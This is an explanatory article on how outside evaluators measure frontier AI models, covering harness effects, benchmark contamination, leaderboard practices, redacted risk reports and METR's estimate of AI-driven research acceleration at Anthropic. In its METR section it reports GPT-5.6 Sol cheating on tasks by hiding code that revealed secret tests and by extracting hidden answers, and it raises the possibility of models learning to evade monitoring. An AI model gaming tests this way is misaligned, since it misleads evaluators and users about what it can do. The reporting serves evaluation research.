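On 3 September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing context. Context is the text that a model can take into account at one time. It fills up over a long game, and the software that selects what to keep can determine whether the model still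 has access to a rule it discovered a hundred moves earlier.

Both scores are genuine, but they measure different things. The lower one, which the foundation treats as the like-for-like figure, is suitable for comparing models. The higher one shows what OpenAI's model and software can do together, which matters more to someone worried about what the company could build. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. Comparing the 99.9 per cent score with another model's score on the Standard harness would credit Astra with what its software contributed.

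Even a common harness may suit one company's model better than another's. ShellBench, a test of everyday tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts, ran models in five harnesses. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which summarises a TechCrunch story, Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but lost to it in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56 per cent in Pi and 38.1 per cent in Claude Code. The choice of model generally affected results more than the harness did, but the harness mattered more for stronger models than for weaker ones. If that pattern holds, scores without a named harness will become less informative as models improve.

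### One set of runs, three scores

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR collects tasks of many lengths, records which ones the model completes, and fits a curve of this form:

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the horizon, the task length t at which the probability of success is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model that completes half of its eight-hour tasks has a horizon of eight hours. If it completed three-quarters of them and β were 1, its horizon would be 24 hours. Results on a few long tasks can therefore change the estimate a great deal. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more.

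GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of these tasks. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a secret set of tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. It calculated the horizon in three ways.

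| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Time horizons had been doubling roughly every four months, so the choice of scoring rule can change the result as much as about a year and a half of progress would.

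The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense for customers who want working software, because a model that games the tests gives them nothing they can use. But a model that cheats may have been able to solve the task honestly, in which case the rule understates its ability. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks. The rate of cheating may also depend on how the tester words the instructions.

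METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. METR based this judgement on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so on this point the independent evaluation depended partly on the developer's own evidence.

The measurements would have been noisy even without cheating. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving METR with too few failures to set an upper limit. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

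### Faults in the tests themselves

Outsiders often learn of contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, only if the developer tells them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 at first stated that the company had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test from the ARC Prize Foundation. On the day of release, Anthropic issued a correction stating that the training data had also included the public test questions. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test with the foundation's scores on a semi-private set, on which the model had not trained. Someone using only the public questions would have had no way to notice the problem.

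SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI assembled in 2024 with the help of human reviewers, was for a long time the standard test of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that models often failed, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had test cases that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training.

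At least 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set, are faulty. If their tests rejected every honest solution, a perfect programmer would score no more than 84 per cent. A model that had memorised the original fixes could still pass by using the exact names or structure the tests expected. Faulty tests and memorisation therefore don't cancel out, and at the top of the ranking, higher scores can reflect memory rather than skill. OpenAI had a commercial interest in which tests people use, but it was also criticising its own work. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

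Epoch AI found errors in its own test as well. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, the hardest of which are in Tier 4. In June 2026 Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the new version, or 42 problems out of 43. Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. The improvement is clearly very large, but the two scores are for different sets of problems, and the early one is not accurate to the nearest percentage point.

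Epoch AI keeps most of the problems secret to prevent contamination, so few outsiders could have found the errors. Secrecy slows the correction of mistakes here for the same reason it does in a closed laboratory. However, in January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that one developer, OpenAI, had funded the original collection and had access to most of its problems and solutions, except for a held-out set.

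### Private trials on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard now run by the company LMArena, ranks models by users' votes. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They looked for unannounced models partly by asking anonymous models which company had made them.

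"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model on the site before choosing one to publish. Meta had tested 27 before the release of Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2 and 20.4 per cent of all the data from the site's contests between models, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 per cent.

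Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions raises the score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 versions have the same true quality, and chance in the voting gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model and got scores 17 points apart.

Data from the leaderboard can also help a company tune a model to the voters' preferences. In another experiment, adding such data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

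LMArena replied that any provider may submit models for private testing, and that it is not unfair if one company chooses to test more often than another. It said that it publishes scores only for models that providers release, and it called the study's simulations flawed. It also objected that the large gain in the ArenaHard experiment was not a gain on the leaderboard, because ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes.

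The reply about ArenaHard is fair, but the reply about published scores is only partly convincing. If LMArena collected fresh votes after release and counted only those, the advantage from luck would disappear. The company would still have chosen the version that best suited this group of voters, and a reader who did not know about the other 26 versions could mistake that for general quality. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the result too. But their proposed remedy, a public limit on private versions and no hidden scores, would help readers whichever company gained from it.

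Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 had already shown how misleading the choice of version could be. The company advertised second place for an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. The version the public could download ranked 32nd.

### METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5

Evaluators with access to a model before release can investigate harder questions than leaderboards cover. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on 22 September 2026. METR asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

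METR had 10 business days of access through an API, the interface that software uses to send requests to a model. The EU's Code of Practice, as quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, calls 20 days appropriate for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had. Evaluators need time to design new tests as well as run old ones. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

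METR used five tasks. One was a dataset for testing how well a model reasons about conceptual arguments. Another was a low-budget form of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps.

The speedrun is useful because it resembles real research and produces a number. METR estimated in an earlier study, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, that people spent about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, on each 1 per cent of extra speed. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve an already fast version. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but careful checking showed that their gains were random noise, so a tester who had accepted the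 models' first results would have reported four successes instead of two.

METR found that Opus 5.5 improved moderately on Claude Fable 5.1, with no sudden jump, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*. On long tasks, METR saw weaknesses that a human specialist would probably have avoided, and it thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. These findings bear mainly on the first question. The second concerns what had already happened inside Anthropic, and five tasks run through an API can provide little evidence about that. METR returned to the second question, using Anthropic's private evidence, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

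The terms also affect how far readers can rely on the findings. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR's approval offers some protection, since it could have refused to sign, but readers cannot see what Anthropic changed. OpenAI's lawyers and press staff likewise had to approve the post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR stated that this review had not altered its conclusions or tone. It also warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on nonpublic information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

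Anthropic presented the test as slightly stronger evidence than METR had. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model remained far from replacing its researchers and that internal measures showed no sustained AI-driven doubling of the pace of development. It adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That is true, but the findings of a test of the model alone would probably also have been consistent with a somewhat faster pace, and METR had said that it was not verifying compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

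Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names the evaluators METR and Frontier Design, and in the next sentence praises the model's results on Anthropic's own alignment tests. A hurried reader could conclude that METR had approved the model's alignment, but METR's summary did not assess it.

### Harder tasks and human judges

By autumn METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's results for public models on a new set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, describes the new set as having much longer tasks than before and some open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that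 need judgement than on coding.

In one of the new tasks, models designed an evaluation of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks come closer to testing research taste than the speedrun does, because no program can mark the answers.

Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply in subjects like coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, and testers have favoured these subjects for the same reason. This overlap affects how far the older results carry over to real research. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it makes tests overstate what models can do in ordinary work, and cites OpenAI's records of its own use of AI. In those records, the length of task that models completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly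 from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. The comparison is useful, but outsiders cannot check the records, and Naam had little data from Anthropic because it had not released similarly detailed records.

Human judges make a test more relevant but less precise. METR's staff know what a useful evaluation looks like, but another group might be more generous, so anyone repeating the study would need judges with similar standards. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who also worked on *The Leaderboard Illusion*, welcomed the more creative tests and said that much more work was needed.

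### Proofs and discoveries

Outsiders can check some claims without access to the model. One example is a mathematical proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. The reader has to trust only a small checking program that anyone can run, not the person or machine that wrote the proof. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean matches the one announced, and that the proof does not assume something it should have proved.

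On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Readers should treat those without Lean proofs as unverified until specialists have checked them.

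If, hypothetically, 200 of the manuscripts had no formal proof and each took a specialist 40 hours to check, checking them all would take 8,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Only a handful of people may be qualified to read any one paper. A company can now produce mathematics faster than people can referee it, so the Lean proofs are more valuable than their number suggests.

A correct proof establishes the theorem, but not claims about the model, such as how much people helped it, how many other problems it failed on, or what the attempt cost. To check them, an outsider would need the transcripts and a list of every problem tried.

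The same distinction applies to the dispute over an enzyme system. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. The New York Times then asked in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) how much of the work was Claude's. A group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

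Other biologists don't need to know anything about Claude to test whether the enzymes work as described. But to decide who contributed what, they would need the group's dated notebooks, everything the group told Claude, and Claude's replies in order. Claude might have proposed the central idea, connected results that the group already had, or restated a conclusion that was implicit in what it read. "Helped discover" would be accurate in all three cases, but it can give the public an exaggerated idea of what the model could do without four years of someone else's work.

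### When the model changes or disappears

Unlike a theorem, a model on a company's servers may not stay available for checking. If a researcher in 2027 got 50 per cent where a published study had 62.7, the first result might have been wrong, the company might have altered the model, or the harness might have changed. She would need the original model to test these explanations one at a time, and without it could only report that the results differ. The stable access that Charnock and colleagues recommend for replication would also make it harder for developers to report only their best runs.

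Sometimes a model remains available but outside researchers lose a way of studying it. Opus 5.5's preserved thinking feature stops newer API accounts from editing the model's earlier context. Anthropic introduced it to make copying the model harder, according to Help Net Security. Researchers also edit context, for example to test whether changing a step in a model's reasoning changes its answer. Those with newer accounts cannot repeat such experiments on Opus 5.5.

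Leaderboards based on pairwise contests become less reliable if models leave before being matched against newer ones, because the scores then depend on chains of indirect comparisons. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 models as silently retired from Chatbot Arena, many more than the 47 on its official list of retired models.

Publishing records partly substitutes for keeping the model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR releases its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can repeat its calculations and try other assumptions. But they would need full transcripts, not just a table of passes and failures, to discover that METR had missed a case of cheating. Open weights solve the problem properly, since anyone who has saved a copy can run the same model years later.

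### Beyond black-box access

In 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers who see only a system's outputs cannot audit it rigorously. These testers can find particular failures but have little basis for predicting others, cannot study the system's parts separately, and get limited help in explaining what went wrong. The paper called for access to the model's internals and to information such as documentation and training methods.

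At the time, many outside evaluators could do little more than send prompts. Access has since improved, though unevenly. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, along with the model's raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire about risk. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, developed the general argument of 2024 into their three access levels. They also cite later work on open-weight models in which testers with access to a model's internals evaluated its robustness better than testers limited to prompts.

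Companies have reason to be cautious, because someone who can see the probabilities of a model's output words can work out parts of its architecture. Charnock and colleagues note this risk and suggest supplying such tools through a controlled interface, so that evaluators can use them without having the model's weights.

Deeper access to a model would still not let outside evaluators verify some claims. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it and the company had shared the incidents. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, it might be behaving better or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR believes an ordinary test before release cannot determine which, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

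## Reviews that use laboratories' private evidence

Some claims about a model depend on records that its developer keeps private, such as scores for unreleased models or answers to an internal survey. Since October 2025, several companies have let METR read such records and publish its opinion of them. Readers of these reviews learn things that nobody could discover by testing the product, but they have to take much of it on trust because METR can't show them everything it read.

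### Criticising a developer's argument

Most outside evaluators design their own tests and report the results. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic instead wrote out its argument that a risk was low, and METR looked for faults in it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claims about sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk as very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

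METR read the report with and without Anthropic's redactions and gave its opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate. Part of the report's argument was that the models were a continuation of earlier ones, so Anthropic told METR how much effective compute (processing power adjusted for better methods) had grown from one model to the next. METR also asked for assurances about the models the report covered. When Anthropic published the review, it wrote that METR had endorsed the company's risk rating but doubted some of the argument and evidence.

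A critic can work fairly quickly under this arrangement, because the developer has already collected the evidence and explained its conclusions. But the developer also chooses the question, so if it never considers a way the model could cause harm, a critic who goes through the report claim by claim may not consider it either.

Criticism can also show that an argument is bad without showing that its conclusion is false, as in METR's review of the automated-research section in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the report's evidence. It still agreed with the rating because its own tests suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so since its release. The absence of public reports would be much weaker evidence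 for an unreleased model, since few people could report on it.

The same review found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer. METR had already criticised the survey for its small sample, which made one answer matter more than it would in a large survey. A member of the public could not have found the mistake, because the report only summarised the results.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. It published one version of the review for the report of 11 February and another for a revised draft that Anthropic sent on 3 March, and it expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the draft (METR, 2026). METR used other sources besides the material Anthropic gave it, including its own time-horizon measurement and early results from tests it had not released (METR, 2026).

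Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August, covered the period to 15 July. In it, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October and its section on automated research in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

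The table sets out these reviews, with dates from METR's *Updates*, and the larger assessment that METR published in November.

| Subject and date of publication | What METR saw | Control over text and evidence | Conclusion or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, 28 October 2025 | Drafts with and without redactions, and other nonpublic material | Anthropic redacted its own report, and METR commented on the redactions | METR endorsed the rating, with doubts about parts of the argument |
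| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, 12 March 2026 | The unredacted report and other nonpublic evidence | Anthropic kept some passages out of the public report | METR reviewed two drafts and expected the public report to change |
| February report on automated research, 8 May 2026 | Nonpublic material supplied for this review and an earlier one | Anthropic published summaries of internal evidence, and METR did not judge whether it should have published more | The report did not support its conclusion, but METR agreed with the conclusion on other evidence |
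| August report, 20 October (misalignment) and 5 November 2026 (automated research) | For automated research, a private version of the report and extensive internal data | For automated research, Anthropic could redact nonpublic information, and METR could disclose that it had | For automated research, the risk was low but the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold |
| Assessment of AI research acceleration, 5 November 2026 | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | As for the automated-research review | Progress was about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI |

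### One procedure for four companies

METR built the argument itself in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which it describes as a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI did not.

The assessment covered the period from 16 February to 16 March. METR used its access to the companies' internal models to write a private report for each company as well as the public one. It could publish a company's nonpublic evidence only with that company's approval. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

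Asking all four companies the same questions about the same month makes it easier to distinguish a problem at one company from a problem across the industry. However, readers can compare only what the companies let METR publish. If three of them approved a figure for publication and the fourth did not, readers could not tell whether the fourth had a worse result or a stricter legal department. METR would know, and its private reports let it tell each company what it could not publish.

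### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's largest investigation of this kind ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and examined only how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly six months of work for one person over the eleven weeks. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, the units in which companies meter model use, and METR used them mostly to analyse data.

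uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* includes a German version of METR's summary, which lists what Anthropic shared. METR received figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used for each, and internal models' test scores. It also received Anthropic's analyses of acceleration and forecasts for future models, and interviewed the staff responsible.

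METR received far more information than an evaluator normally gets, but it still relied mostly on Anthropic's own measurements. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. METR could check whether a conclusion followed from the scores, but it was less able to check the scores themselves. For example, if Anthropic had tested its newer models with a better harness than the older ones, some of the apparent acceleration would have come from the harness. Nothing suggests that this happened, but ruling it out would require access to the models or complete records of each test.

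Companies have a reason to limit reviewers' access to private evidence, because a reviewer that holds several laboratories' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that it had experienced two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### The estimate of twice the earlier pace

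The assessment's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the estimated rate, scores would rise in one year by nearly as much as they previously did in two.

That interval covers only the statistical uncertainty of one analysis. Lorica reports that other analytical choices gave estimates between 1.1, or hardly any acceleration, and 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, 1.9 overstates the acceleration, because part of the later rise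 only made up for the understatement.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Unlike the figure of 1.9, this is a subjective estimate based on all of the evidence, including evidence METR could not publish. Most of the staff on the project shared this view, though some disagreement remained among them.

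METR cautioned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. In the invented example, if the normal pace was 13 points a year, a rise of 19 points would be an acceleration by a factor of less than 1.5. METR also said it might have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates seemed to have increased again recently and the index had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

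METR had thought beforehand that a clear acceleration was unlikely, because research tends to get harder as the easy improvements run out and progress depends on compute, which a company cannot increase at will. METR's surprise was itself unexpected to Zvi, since people at the laboratories had been saying for months that research was speeding up. But METR's doubts make its result slightly more credible, because it did not set out expecting to confirm what the company said.

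### Models the public has not seen

Including scores for unreleased models measurably raised the estimate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7. According to Infobae, METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. In the invented example, the two figures correspond to 17 and 19 points a year.

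Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 were codenames for METR's use, and The Indian Express quotes METR as understanding that Anthropic uses other names internally. METR also had data on a model called Unreleased 2022, which shows that Anthropic was already withholding a model from release in its early years.

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its August risk report and said it had no plans to release it. Many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed predicted lasting internal use, and Anthropic's statement fits that prediction better than it fits a short delay before launch. However, a company may also decline to sell a model because a better one is nearly ready.

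Including the unreleased models changes the shape of the trend as well as its slope. The newer internal models make it much harder to argue that Anthropic made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. Zvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could make that argument. METR had the internal models' scores within weeks of the end of training, while an outsider without access would have had to wait for a public release, which might never happen.

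### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic was certainly using more compute, but increases in compute had also contributed to progress in the earlier period, so training compute could explain a faster pace only if it had grown faster than before.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration as of October 2026. This figure is much less certain than the statement about compute. METR thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution had grown since. Most of that contribution came from people using AI as an assistant, and METR saw only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

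Staff gave far higher figures when asked about their own work. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and only about their own work.

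METR knew from its own work how much the wording of such questions matters. In a survey it published in May (METR, 2026), respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI, but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR had expected this difference because people may use the time they save on tasks that were not worth doing before. It had tentative reasons to think even the lower answers were too high.

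A gain of 12 times for individuals could in theory produce a gain of two times for the company. Suppose that multiplying the staff's output by x multiplies the pace of progress by x^a, where a is between 0 and 1 because progress also depends on compute and other things. Then

12^a = 2 gives a = ln 2 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.28.

Every employee's answer to the polls could be accurate, and the index could also be right, if staff output had a weight of about 0.28. Nobody knows the real weight, which is another reason the polls are such weak evidence of the company's pace.

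In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the effect on individuals from public figures alone. Anthropic had said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa used several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. In the simple formula above, eight times as much code doubles output if coding has a weight of one third, because 8^(1/3) = 2.

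Kwa's method needs no private access, but it assumes that each line of code is worth as much as a line written before 2025 and is no more verbose. An outsider can't check that assumption without reading the code. Other METR staff disagreed with the analysis, and Kwa notes that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had. The estimate is also of researchers' output, not the company's progress, so its agreement with the later figure of about two doesn't confirm either figure.

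### What Anthropic had told the public

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company also said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases. METR could compare the public report with a private version, which was less definite.

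*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's review concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

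The public sentence accurately reflected Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. A reader could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and could not have known that Anthropic thought the true figure might already be above two. Such omissions matter most near a threshold. If a company thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it has passed a warning level, "not yet" is a poor summary, even though it is more likely than not to be true.

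In September, the system card for Opus 5.5 said that internal measures showed no sustained AI-driven doubling of the pace of development. METR's result, six weeks later, appears to contradict this but mostly does not. Anthropic's statement was only about the part of the speed-up that AI caused, while the figure of 1.9 covers every cause. In the invented example, progress rose from 10 points a year to 19. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 9 points, Anthropic would have gained 11.8 points without it, so the acceleration due to AI is

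19 ÷ 11.8 ≈ 1.6.

This simplifies by treating AI's contribution in the earlier period as zero. On the same assumption, total progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the earlier rate before AI alone had doubled it. METR's ranges for total progress, 1.5 to 2.8 for the index and 1.3 to 3 overall, both include that figure. The evidence therefore fits Anthropic's statement better than it fits an AI-driven doubling, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. METR also had later data, because Model 4 finished training in September or October, and a very recent increase in pace would not yet be "sustained".

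Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence less favourably to Anthropic. In a comment that Zvi quotes, Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules. This was Cotra's personal reading of METR's report and the policy. METR said only in its formal review that the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. With estimates this uncertain, whether a company has crossed its threshold depends heavily on how the threshold defines progress, which baseline it uses, and whether it requires proof that the company has crossed it or proof that it hasn't.

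### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information from METR's assessment. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

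METR said that the report did not achieve transparency about the evidence, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal for questions this serious. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. A different reviewer with the same documents might have reached a different estimate. METR disclosed the terms of the review, but readers cannot work out how often a reviewer in its position would be wrong, and they would need that error rate for a calculation like the earlier Bayesian one.

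The redactions make METR's least certain finding the hardest for outsiders to check. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to further progress over the next 12 months, but it said that it was not confident in this view and had changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information. Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. Readers can more easily argue about the growth rate on the index, because they know the rate, its confidence interval, and how much it changes under other methods of analysis.

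In the statement that ETV Bharat printed, Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they made it harder for others to check METR's work. But he thought it would be wrong to publish exactly what was driving the speed-up, because the information was commercially sensitive and publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off and said he thought Anthropic had made the right call, though the company was still assessing the pros and cons. He also said that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, and that many of them matched his own.

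The argument for redaction is serious, because a document explaining how to double the pace of AI research would help every competitor, including the least careful. The argument is strongest for training methods and weaker for measurements of pace. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted evidence was of each kind, and Anthropic, which decided what to redact, has a commercial interest in that decision.

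Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest such offering ever, according to KSL. The timing gave the company a strong interest in how the public understood the report, though it did not necessarily want a low number. Investors might welcome the news that its research had doubled in speed, while regulators might be alarmed by it. Readers also have to take Anthropic's reasons for the redactions on trust.

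An expiry date on the redactions would partly address McCandlish's concern. If rivals usually catch up within three to eight months, much of the evidence about how Anthropic worked in October 2026 will be of limited use to them by the end of 2027, but researchers could still use it to check whether METR was right. A second, independent reviewer could also examine the same evidence, though this would not help the public judge for itself.

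McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of its research, including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. Such a report can help outsiders most by disclosing evidence that METR had to leave out. Where it agrees with METR, it adds little confirmation, because both rely on the same internal data.

Lorica considers the central finding significant despite the redactions and limited access. Brinsa is more critical and considers the difference between the public and private versions of the August report more important. The two views are compatible. The speed-up is probably real. But the public learned how close Anthropic's August estimate was to a twofold speed-up only because an outsider was allowed to read the private version.

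### Queries and regular figures

Outsiders can sometimes learn from private data without reading it. In an August 2026 pilot, three outside teams queried about 250,000 conversations with Claude without seeing the raw chats. This arrangement protects users' privacy and lets outsiders choose their own questions instead of waiting for the company to publish an answer.

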